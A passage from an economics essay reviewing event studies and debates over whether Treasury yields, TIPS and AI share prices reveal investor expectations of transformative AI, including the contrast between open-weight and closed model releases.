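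Long-term Treasury yields fell around these release dates, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. TIPS yields fell too. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release.

Ten basis points is small compared with the usual noise. If the 10-year yield moves about 6 basis points on an ordinary day, it can easily drift by 45 basis points over 60 trading days for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over 30 releases would cut that noise to 8 or 9 basis points, but only if the periods around the releases didn't overlap.

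The windows around the releases overlap a lot, because 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. For example, 26 February 2025 was two days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one day before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The regression splits that day's change among the typical effect two days after a release, the typical effect one day before, and similar terms for other releases that winter. This works only if every release has about the same effect and the effects add together.

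### Could the fall be chance?

To see how often chance alone would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 30 random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each year, and ran the same regression on them. They did this 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the fraction of these placebo sets with a change at least as extreme as the real one, in either direction. For the 10-year TIPS yield, it is 0.01 when the window covers 15 trading days on each side of the release, and 0.08 when it covers 30 on each side.

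They tested seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities, and with twelve tests, at least one striking result is more likely to appear by chance. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme change among all twelve with the most extreme change in each placebo set. The corrected p-value is 0.039 for the 15-day window and 0.132 for the 30-day window. Only the 15-day result is significant at the 5% level, and doubling its p-value to account for the two windows gives 0.078.

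Random dates also don't account for the clustering that may occur when developers hurry out models in response to a rival's release. A second test preserves any clustering by keeping the real release dates and shifting the whole series of yields backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. It gives corrected p-values of 0.080 and 0.150, but has to leave out releases after early July 2025.

Other checks mostly support the finding. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, so a banking panic could have caused some of the fall in yields, but the result does not depend on any single date. It also holds after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. When Andrews and Farboodi drop two or three dates, yields still fall around the releases that brought good news about AI progress, but the fall is no longer statistically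 significant for some combinations of dropped dates.

### Good news and disappointments

To separate impressive releases from disappointing ones, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, handle general robotics tasks and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the time of the other 13.

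Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. The table shows the corrected p-values.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
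| 13 that pushed the forecast back | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when one group has only 13 events. A more direct test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For the 10-year TIPS yield in the 15-day window, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.61 (1 would mean an identical order), so yields tended to fall most when the forecast date came forward most. In the 30-day window the correlation is only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

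If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the 13 "bad" releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases weren't bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. But the probability was above 95% by late 2023 and had little room to rise after that, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

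### Shares as a whole barely reacted

Andrews and Farboodi ran the same regression on the S&P 500 and on Nvidia, whose chips several major developers use. Apart from short periods early in the window, both behaved around model releases much as they did around random dates. Investors added about $19 trillion to the value of AI companies between November 2022 and November 2025, but there is no sign that most of this gain came around model releases. It more likely came around earnings reports and spending plans, which bear directly on profits.

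This is the reverse of the usual puzzle, because bond investors seem to react to model releases, which have no direct connection with government debt, while shareholders as a group don't seem to.

However, the share data are too noisy to rule out a reaction. If the S&P 500 has a volatility of 16% a year, it typically moves about 8% over 60 trading days, and averaging over 17 releases leaves a margin of error of nearly 4%. For Nvidia, with an assumed volatility of 50%, the margin is about 12%. In the earlier example with a 7% required return and 2% growth, a 10-basis-point fall in the real yield raises share prices by only 2%, which would be too small to detect in the S&P 500 data.

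Comparing companies with each other removes much of this noise. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured each company's exposure to AI by how its shares tend to move in weeks when use of AI models grows unusually fast. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and handles about 2% of the world's AI traffic. Around 29 releases by leading developers, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for standard influences on share returns reduces the gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant.

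So releases seem to change investors' views about which companies AI will help or hurt. The winners include more than chipmakers, since exposure was most positive in retail. It was most negative in health care and non-durable goods. Rises in some shares can offset falls in others, which may partly explain why the S&P 500 shows so little response.

### What would the fall mean for growth?

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the rule for the safe real rate to infer beliefs from the fall in yields. They look at forward rates for periods starting ten years after each release. These rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates, and a fall that large occurred in only about 1.3% of their placebo sets.

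Under the rule, three things could lower a forward rate: slower expected growth, more uncertainty about growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money stops mattering). Uncertainty about the growth trend matters more at longer horizons, so it should have lowered the rate for year 20 more than the rate for year 11. Rates fell by about the same amount across that range, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part.

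That leaves two explanations for the fall in interest rates. If growth explains all of it and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If extreme outcomes explain all of it, the average release lowered their yearly probability by 0.098 percentage points.

Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS also shows that extreme outcomes can't be the only explanation. A ten-year Treasury and a ten-year TIPS would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move their prices by the same proportion. But ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS of the same maturity, particularly at nine years or more, so expected inflation probably fell as well.

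The implied changes in expectations are implausible when added up. Thirty releases would have lowered expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, enough to cut 2% growth to 0.5%, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would need to have put that chance at 2.9% or more in November 2022. The 30-year real yield was then only 1.6%, which would leave minus 1.3% for impatience and ordinary growth combined.

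The forward rate for years 10 to 30 also rose by 1.2 points over the same three years. If releases had lowered it by 2.9 points, other forces would have had to raise it by about 4 points. The 2.9-point total is probably inflated because the periods overlap, so a fall on a single day can count toward several releases.

Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible, because everyone in it shares in whatever the economy produces. Without that assumption, yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth. Savers may expect to miss out on the gains, as in Maresca's later model, or the owners who receive the gains may save most of them, as in Caballero's model. Lustig, Kung and Paron think faster growth makes government debt safer. They note that expected inflation and the extra yield on long bonds also fell around releases, as their explanation predicts.

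Some of Andrews and Farboodi's other results count against that public-finance explanation. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around releases, and yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with Treasury yields. If the government alone had become a safer borrower, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but it didn't around the 17 good-news releases.

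### Open-weight models have the opposite effect

Almost all of these models were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the developer or its partners. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and others, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases.

| Fifteen trading days after the release | Closed | Open-weight | Difference |
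|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield (basis points) | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| 30-year TIPS yield (basis points) | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

Across all 47 releases, the effect on yields is close to zero. If open-weight releases belong in the sample, investors may not have changed their overall expectations much, and the implausible totals disappear.

The gap between the two kinds of release is more reliable than the rise after open-weight ones. For Treasuries, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The rise after open-weight releases, however, falls within the normal range in some tests against random dates.

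The rents explanation predicts this pattern, because competition from a free model should lower the value of the leading developers and, if anything, raise real yields. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia and four other big technology companies did worse after open-weight releases than after closed ones, though most of the differences were too imprecise to rule out chance. The gap for the S&P 500 disappears in the full sample.

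The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day, and news reports attributed the fall to R1. A study that tracks prices for only a few days after each release would miss a delayed fall like this one.

The size of the effect on yields is harder to explain. Twenty-three open-weight releases at 11 basis points each would raise long yields by about 2.5 percentage points in total. Even if $1.35 trillion of extra AI profit were only a third of the new output, that output would add about 1.2 points to yearly growth. Competition over how to divide the output can't plausibly raise long yields by twice the amount it adds to growth.

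Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back. This casts some doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's most significant results, which come from that split. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell after good news, but the result was less significant.

The results from both ways of dividing the releases could be due to chance. Björkegren also tried splitting them by performance, distance from the best model available and country of origin, and only licensing made a consistent difference. With fewer than 50 events, a researcher who tries five ways of dividing them has a fair chance of finding one that seems to matter.

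### Shorter windows and the neutral rate

A window of 31 or 61 trading days picks up a lot of other news, including jobs reports, Federal Reserve meetings and tariffs. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, prefer three days, from the day before a release to the day after. They argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to work out quickly what news means. They also correct Andrews and Farboodi's release date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, based on Google's records.

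They focus mainly on the neutral rate, measured as the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Four models estimate it daily from bond prices. All four remove the term premium, the extra yield investors want for tying up their money for years. Two also adjust for how hard TIPS are to trade.

The next table shows, in basis points, how much each estimate rose from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, and how much of that change came within the three-day windows.

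| Model | Total change | Around 26 AI release dates | Around 52 budget events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | +96 | −27 | +17 |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | +147 | −35 | +34 |
| TIPS only | +123 | −26 | +18 |
| TIPS only, adjusted for trading difficulty | +100 | −23 | +21 |

The neutral rate rose by roughly a percentage point, even though AI news lowered it by about a quarter of a point. Three of the four falls are statistically significant, two of them only at the 10% level. Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and estimates of the neutral rate fell around Federal Reserve meetings, so Christensen and Rudebusch consider most of the rise unexplained.

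Market yields fell further than these estimates. The forward real rate for years five to ten fell by about 63 basis points in total during the AI windows, though this fall isn't statistically significant. The estimated falls of 23 to 35 basis points suggest that a third to a half of the 63-point fall came from lower expected short-term rates. Most of the rest came from a smaller term premium.

PIMCO, a large bond manager, found something similar on 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model. The same forward rate rose by about 100 basis points overall after January 2023 but fell by a total of about 100 on those 43 days. That is a large fall. If the rate moves by 6 basis points on an ordinary day, its total change over 43 randomly chosen days would typically be about 40, up or down. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to the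 term premium.

Expected growth should mainly affect the short-term rates that investors expect, rather than the term premium, which is the compensation they require for holding long bonds. A fall in the premium is therefore more consistent with growing demand for safety, or more confidence in the public finances, than with gloomier growth forecasts.

The Federal Reserve may also be part of the explanation. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, has called AI "structurally disinflationary", which could justify lower interest rates for some time. Andrews and Farboodi found that after good AI news, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, as they would if investors expected easier monetary policy. An expected boom in the 2040s shouldn't have much effect on a two-year bond. But Warsh wasn't yet chair during the period the study covers.

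The table compares the average changes per release, in basis points. For Christensen and Rudebusch and for PIMCO, the average is the total change divided by the number of releases or release days.

| Study | Window | Rate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björkegren, closed models | 31 trading days | 30-year Treasury yield | −13 to −18 |
| Lustig, Kung and Paron, 17 releases | 15 days | 10-year Treasury yield | −9.0 |
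| Lustig, Kung and Paron, 17 releases | 3 days | 10-year Treasury yield | −6.6 |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | 3 days | 10-year TIPS yield | −3.7 |
| PIMCO | 1 day | Forward real rate, years 5 to 10 | −2.3 |

These five studies use many of the same releases, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also measure different rates, but the fall in yields tends to be smaller in shorter windows. Either news leaks early and investors take time to absorb it, or the longer windows include unrelated events that happened to lower yields.

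Information about new models does leak before release. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds of GPT-5 appearing in a given week began to move four days before its release. But yields typically start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which is too early for either example to explain.

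### Too many surprises in the same direction

Prices should react only to the part of a release that investors didn't expect. Investors knew that OpenAI would eventually follow GPT-4 with something better. If GPT-5 was about as good as they had expected, its release should not have moved yields, even if they believed that AI would transform the economy. Event studies can therefore show that investors changed their minds, but not what they believed beforehand.

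Surprises should also roughly cancel out over time, because investors who underestimated one model should expect more of the next. Releases should then raise yields about as often as they lower them. Yet the studies of mostly closed models find that yields fell on average around releases over about three years. AI may have kept beating expectations, but a fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 0.8%, and an investor who spotted the pattern in 2024 could have bought Treasuries two weeks before each expected release. If enough investors had done so, the pattern should have faded.

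Some analysts think AI has raised yields. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reported that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reported a similar view from JPMorgan Private Bank.

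Both sides could be right, because investors learn about AI from more than model releases. If hyperscalers announce another $100 billion of spending, investors learn about borrowing and construction, and yields should rise. A release gives them more information about AI's abilities, including which jobs it can do. The October 2026 scare that Yardeni described fits this distinction, because yields fell on bad news about data centre revenue. A fair test would need the dates of spending plans and earnings as well as model releases.

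### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how shares and real yields should respond if a new model is better than investors expected. "Other shares" means shares in companies outside the AI industry.

| Explanation | AI shares | Other shares | Real yields | Does the evidence fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth shared by everyone | Up if γ is below 1, down if above | Same | Up | No, yields fell after closed releases |
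| A shared boom that may not come | Little change | Little change | Up slightly | Shares fit, yields don't |
| Larger rents for AI companies | Up | Flat or down | Little change | Partly, since yields rose after open-weight releases |
| Lower risk of extinction | Up | Up | Down | Yields fit, but no rise in shares is visible |
| Savers buy AI shares as insurance (Chen) | Up a lot | Up a little | Down at all maturities | Yields fit, but Nvidia shows no clear rise |
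| Worried workers can buy only safe assets (Maresca) | Flat or down | Flat or down | Down | Yes, for closed models |
| Owners save their gains (Caballero) | Up | Up | Down, mainly for later years | Partly, since short TIPS yields fell most |
| Safer public finances | Little change | Little change | Down, for government bonds only | Partly, but corporate yields fell too |
| Separate investors, or a share bubble | Up | Flat | No change | No, bonds reacted and Nvidia didn't clearly |

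Maresca's later model fits the closed releases best, but mostly because it predicts so little about share prices. It also doesn't explain why the release of a free AI model should have the opposite effect from the release of a closed one. If workers fear that AI will take their jobs, a capable AI model that any employer can download should worry them at least as much as one that OpenAI sells access to, and yields should fall after both releases.

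The rents explanation predicts a difference between closed and open-weight models, but not a fall of 13 basis points or more after a closed release. Combining it with the threat to wages would explain more of the evidence. Both kinds of model would then threaten wages, but the developer of a closed model would keep most of the gain, while an open-weight model would make AI cheaper for everyone. Nobody has yet tested this combined explanation on releases after 2025.

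## Which market says more about expectations of transformative AI?

Long real yields bear more directly than AI share prices on expectations of transformative AI, because transformative AI is about living standards and survival. Share prices better reflect how much money investors expect AI companies to make, while yields better reflect whether they expect everyone else to get much richer. But many other things move yields, and a small chance of explosive growth barely changes them. We can tell some of the most important possibilities apart only by looking at two prices together.

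### Four objections to share prices

In an appendix to their 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it "simply futile" to extract expectations about AI from share prices, for four reasons.

- Fear of extinction lowers share prices while hope of a boom raises them, and an observer sees only the net effect.
- AI companies might not keep the profits even if all went well. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise any company that built something so powerful.
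- The company that gets there first might not be listed on a stock exchange.
- Faster growth also raises the discount rate, so it can make the whole market cheaper.

One commenter answered the third objection with the example of Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. According to rumours, Microsoft could earn up to $105 billion in return. The commenter calculated that, at Microsoft's valuation of ten times revenue, this would add about $1 trillion to its value, or 60%. Another commenter pointed out that the multiple applies to yearly revenue, while the $105 billion was a total. Spread over ten years, it would justify a rise of about 6%. Microsoft's shares rose about 1% when it announced the deal, which is within normal daily variation.

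So a private lab's success can reach a listed share, but in a diluted form that is easy to miss.

Events since then have weakened two of the objections. OpenAI dropped its profit cap when it restructured in October 2025. By November 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. Once the leading labs are listed, investors will be able to price them directly, although a few months of trading won't reveal much about the 2040s. The objections about extinction and discount rates are as strong as they were in 2023.

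### Barnett's reply

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, who had earlier suggested watching chipmakers' shares, replied in the comments under Chow and colleagues' appendix. He weakly agreed with nearly all of their arguments but thought the conclusion went too far. His main point was that the useful measure is the price of semiconductor shares relative to other shares. If investors begin to expect imminent explosive growth, chipmakers will probably become more profitable than the average company, whatever happens to the market as a whole. Most big chipmakers are already listed, and private rivals would struggle to displace them. Barnett also doubted that real interest rates were any more reliable.

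Using a relative price avoids much of the first and fourth objections, because extinction would wipe out both sets of shares and a higher discount rate lowers the value of both.

The two effects don't cancel completely, because AI companies' profits tend to lie further in the future. Suppose investors require a 7% return and expect dividends to grow at 4% a year for an AI company and 2% for an ordinary one. The AI share sells for 33 times its dividend and the ordinary share for 20 times. If investors then see a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the multiples fall to 25 and 16.7. The AI share loses a quarter of its value, but its price relative to the ordinary share falls by only a tenth.

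*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) proposed a similar test. If investors expected AI to go well, the price gap should widen between assets that become more useful alongside AI and assets AI can replace. If they expected it to go badly, the gap should widen between productive assets and assets people can enjoy now. The paper described asset prices in the spring of 2023 as "pretty normal".

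Nvidia's market value rose roughly fourteenfold, from about $360 billion at the end of 2022 to more than $5 trillion in October 2025. The S&P 500 rose by about 80% over the same period, so Barnett's measure, Nvidia's value relative to the index, went up nearly eightfold, while the 10-year real yield hardly moved. Chow and colleagues had advertised a "mouth-watering" 162% cumulative return from betting on higher real rates over the long run. Barnett pointed out that Nvidia had gained about as much in less than a year.

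That makes Barnett right about chipmakers, and anyone who followed his advice learned early that demand for AI was about to surge. But it doesn't settle the argument about transformative AI, because Nvidia's share price has roughly kept up with its actual sales, which grew from about $6 billion a quarter at the start of 2023 to $81.6 billion a quarter in 2026. Over the same years the US economy grew at an ordinary pace, as the bond market had implied it would.

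A relative price also combines how likely a boom is with how profitable it would be. If we ignore differences in what a dollar is worth in each case, an eightfold rise in Nvidia's price relative to other companies could mean that investors are certain its relative value will be eight times as high, or that they see a 10% chance of its being about 70 times as high and a 90% chance of no change.

### The case against bonds

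Long real yields are hard to interpret because they reflect much besides AI. War, the Federal Reserve and perhaps government deficits moved them in 2026, and the extra yield investors demand for holding long or hard-to-trade bonds also changes. Even people who set interest rates disagree about whether AI will push rates up or down. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects AI to raise the neutral rate by increasing investment and reducing saving, and who raised his own long-run estimate modestly because of higher productivity. Stephen Miran, who was also a governor, shared Kevin Warsh's view that AI allows lower rates.

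Policy can move share and bond prices together. In *Rate Risk and Rate Insurance*, Wang (2026) treats every share as containing something like a bond. Interest rates usually fall in bad times, which raises the value of distant profits just when those profits look worse. Shares are therefore less volatile than changes in expected profits alone would make them. If investors come to expect that inflation or public debt will lead the central bank to cut rates less in the next slump, both shares and bonds become riskier, even without any news about AI.

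Bond yields may also already reflect AI, but not an expectation of explosive growth. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that the AI boom and rising borrowing costs are closely linked, because a long productivity surge is lifting estimates of the neutral rate even as workers' share of GDP declines. The column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. This argument could hold even if AI only raised growth from 2% to 3%.

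Small probabilities are even harder to detect in bond yields, because a bond can't lose more than its whole value. A 20% chance of explosive growth or extinction within thirty years adds at most 0.74 percentage points to the 30-year yield. The 10-year real yield moved by more than that between May and November 2026.

A share's upside has no such limit. If a company would be worth fifty times as much in a boom, a 20% chance of a boom could multiply its share price by about eleven, provided investors would still value an extra dollar as much then as they do now.

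Halperin partly concedes this. He said in the Mercatus Center interview that even 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates, which had already risen by 3 or 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. He claims only that yields rule out growth of 10% or 30% soon.

### Do real rates follow growth?

The bond argument depends on real rates rising when people expect faster growth. To test this, Chow and colleagues compared professional forecasters' survey predictions of growth over the next ten years with 10-year real rates, after adjusting the rates for each government's estimated default risk. They took some of the real rates from inflation-linked bonds. For a larger sample drawn from 89 countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds.

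The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose for each extra point of expected growth.

| Comparison | GDP growth, inflation-linked bonds | Consumption growth, inflation-linked bonds | GDP growth, ordinary bonds | Consumption growth, ordinary bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
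| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Every figure is positive, and nearly all are clearly distinguishable from zero. The average for changes is 0.53, which corresponds to a γ of about a half in the simple rule. Raising growth from 2% to 5% would then raise the real rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and raising it from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 points.

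That last number is an extrapolation far beyond the data. To limit the effect of outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The remaining cases are mostly small revisions, and none resembles an expected jump to 30%.

Growth expectations also explain little of the movement in real rates. The best of the regressions on changes accounts for 10% of the variation. This is a serious problem for detecting expectations of 4% or 5% growth, but a much smaller one for detecting expectations of 30% growth, because a 15-point rise in real rates would far exceed the effect of other influences.

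Chow and colleagues also found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds came before faster growth in four countries, but the sample is smaller than it seems. US data start in 1999 and the comparison stops in 2022, so the 20-year test has only four US starting points, and their 20-year periods mostly overlap.

The paper also uses this relationship to predict growth, while warning that doing so takes it "far too seriously". The US real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and Britain's −0.2% implied 0.7%. On the line through those two predictions, the US yield of 2.92% on 16 November 2026 would imply growth of 4% a year. The US forecast would have risen by 1.4 points in four years, partly because of a war and a central bank, so it isn't reliable.

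Several older studies found a weak link between growth and real rates, or none. *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2019) used data mostly from 1890 to 2016 and did not find that productivity and real rates rise together. Real rates tended to be higher when total hours worked grew faster, and lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, the years when people save most. Andrews and Farboodi list four more studies that found a modest or negative relationship.

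One reason for the disagreement is how researchers measure real rates. Inflation-linked bonds are too recent for a study that starts in 1890, so the older work has to estimate expected inflation, often from past inflation. Chow and colleagues illustrate the possible error with September 2023, when US inflation was 3.7%. A simple statistical model would have projected roughly that rate for the coming year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point error in expected inflation causes an equal error in the real rate, about as much as a two-point change in growth would move it.

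Short-term rates are also a poor test of whether faster growth raises real rates. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a year or two, so high real rates and low growth appear together. Over decades, growth should affect rates rather than the reverse. Lunsford and West look at long-run correlations, which should remove much of this problem.

Chow and colleagues measure real rates better, but Lunsford and West cover a longer period. The newer data almost all come from a period when growth and real rates were both gradually falling, perhaps for separate reasons such as ageing. On balance, the evidence supports the direction of the effect but not any precise size.

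### Splitting a change in rates into three parts

Share and bond prices are only loosely connected, which seems odd if both reflect expected growth. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, explain this by separating the reasons real rates change. They start from the same rule as Chow and colleagues and divide the long-run real rate into parts due to growth, uncertainty and "pure discounting", which is the remainder. Pure discounting works like a change in patience, and could come from ageing or from foreigners wanting more of a country's assets.

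Each part has a different effect on shares. The next table shows how the dividend yield (the yearly dividend divided by the share price) changes when the real rate rises by one percentage point. A higher dividend yield means cheaper shares. γ is 2, and λ (lambda) is the percentage by which dividends rise when consumption rises by 1%.

| Why the real rate rose by 1 point | Change in dividend yield, λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
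|---|---|---|
| More pure discounting | +1 point | +1 point |
| Faster expected growth | +0.5 | 0 |
| Less uncertainty | 0 | −1 |

Only a change in pure discounting always moves share and bond prices in the same direction. Faster growth raises the discount rate but also raises dividends, which offsets some or all of the higher rate's effect on share prices. Less uncertainty raises the safe rate but lowers the equity premium, so share prices can rise.

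Gormsen and Lazarus then measured the three parts, using forecasters' predictions of interest rates, inflation and growth in twelve rich countries from 1990 to 2024, and share option prices to estimate uncertainty. In the United States, the long-run real rate fell by about 2.5 percentage points. Expected growth fell by three-quarters of a point. With their estimated γ of roughly 2, this and a small change in uncertainty together account for about 1.6 points of the fall in the real rate. The remaining 0.9 points, about 35% of the fall, was pure discounting.

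Gormsen and Lazarus next found that, across the G7 countries, changes in share valuations had no relationship with the total change in real rates (adjusted R² of −0.02) but a close one with the pure discounting part (0.79). They didn't use share prices to calculate that part, so the close fit isn't automatic. But the sample is only seven countries, and the pure discounting part is a residual, so it also includes anything the forecasts or the options failed to measure. The 2026 version of the paper, *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, keeps both the 35% and the roughly 80% figures.

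US data over three-year periods show the same pattern. A one-percentage-point rise in pure discounting coincided with a 19% fall in share prices, while a change in expected growth had no clear effect. Across all twelve countries, an extra percentage point of expected growth coincided with share prices about 17% higher, though this result is only weakly significant. The data, like the theory, therefore support Chow and colleagues' objection that growth has an ambiguous effect on share prices.

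Gormsen and Lazarus would count a growing fear of extinction from AI as pure discounting, because extinction risk works like impatience. That fear should raise yields and lower share prices.

The 10-year real yield rose by about 0.9 percentage points between November 2022 and August 2026. If the whole rise had come from investors discounting the future more heavily, and nothing else had changed, US shares should have fallen by about 17%, but they rose by 80%. A large increase in profits could hide the effect of a small fear of extinction on share prices, but it would be hard to argue that such a fear drove both markets.

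Chow and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.5, and Gormsen and Lazarus at 2.1, a large gap given that both use surveys from the same company, Consensus Economics. At 2.1, an expected rise in growth from 2% to 5% would add more than 6 percentage points to real rates, and Halperin's caveat that the increase would be hard to see would be unnecessary.

Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the choice of interest rate. Gormsen and Lazarus use the rates that forecasters predict, while Chow and colleagues use market yields. Forecasters who rely on the textbook rule would build the link between growth and rates into their answers. But errors in measuring expected growth make the effect look smaller than it is, especially in studies of changes, where Gormsen and Lazarus also get smaller estimates. The true effect probably lies between the two, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement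 about 5% growth but very little about 30%.

### Other places to look

Long forward real rates can show when investors expect a boom, but Christensen and Rudebusch warn that changing premiums distort them. Surveys provide a check, because forecasters' answers contain no premium. Professional forecasters' estimates of the neutral rate fell by about 2 percentage points before the pandemic and rose by about 1 percentage point between 2020 and 2025. Federal Reserve policymakers' estimates followed a similar path. Premiums therefore don't explain all of the rise in rates, but the rise is far too small to reflect expectations of explosive growth.

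A forward rate doesn't show why investors expect higher rates, and past patterns may not help explain it. Before 2020, almost all of the long decline in yields happened within three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings, but Christensen and Rudebusch find that this pattern no longer holds.

Prices of long-dated options could separate the chance of a boom from its size, which a share price alone can't. Suppose one group of investors thinks a share will be worth either $80 or $120, with equal odds. Another thinks it has a 95% chance of being worth $80 and a 5% chance of being worth $480. Ignoring interest and risk, both groups would pay $100 for the share. But an option to buy it for $300 is worthless to the first group and worth $9 to the second.

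The price of that option would still depend on who gets rich. If the boom made everyone ten times richer and γ = 1, a dollar in the boom would be worth a tenth as much, and the option would cost only 90 cents. Someone who ignored this would infer a 0.5% chance of the boom instead of 5%. We also can't learn much about 2040 from today's options, because few people trade long-dated ones. Gormsen and Lazarus, for example, wanted to measure uncertainty over about five years but had to use six-month options.

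Claims on a single year's dividends are probably the most promising of the neglected indicators. The buyer receives only the dividends that the companies in an index pay in that year, so the price can be compared with that of a bond that pays in the same year. As in Andrews and Farboodi's comparison of ordinary Treasuries with TIPS, the ratio of the two prices doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

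Suppose investors see a 20% chance that consumption and dividends will be ten times higher in ten years and an 80% chance that neither will change. The table shows how much the price of that year's dividends would rise relative to the bond.

| Who gains from the boom | Price of dividends relative to bond (1 = no chance of a boom) |
|---|---|
| Everyone, γ = 0.5 | 1.66 |
| Everyone, γ = 1 | 1.22 |
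| Everyone, γ = 2 | 1.02 |
| Only people who don't trade these assets | 2.80 |

The ratio rises in every case, so it avoids the ambiguity of the whole market's price. But the signal would be weak at γ = 2 and very strong if savers missed out. It also depends on dividends growing with the economy, which wouldn't happen if new companies took most of the gains.

*The Response of Equity Yields to a Long-Run Shock* (Boons, Diercks and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated prices rather than actual trades to study how prices of this kind respond to news of faster long-run growth. Good news raised expected dividends and left discount rates largely unchanged, and shares in fast-growing companies responded more than shares that are cheap relative to their companies' assets. This is some evidence against the argument that growth raises interest rates, and for using share prices to measure expectations of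 transformative AI. But the shocks in historical data are far smaller than an AI growth explosion, and a shift in discount rates that is too small to notice after ordinary news could be enormous after news of such an explosion.

Corporate investment shows which beliefs managers hold strongly enough to spend money on, and Wachter and Wachter used it to infer how productive they expect AI to be. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that the five largest data centre investors are on course to account for nearly 20% of US private investment by 2027. Yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and some other construction have shrunk. If businesses in general expected explosive growth, they should be expanding too. High interest rates and expensive building materials may be holding some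 of them back, so flat investment doesn't prove that they expect no growth from AI.

Cristina Arellano, an economist at the bank, adds that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. The neutral rate depends more on how fast consumption grows, so a data-centre building boom may affect it less than one would expect from the headline growth figures.

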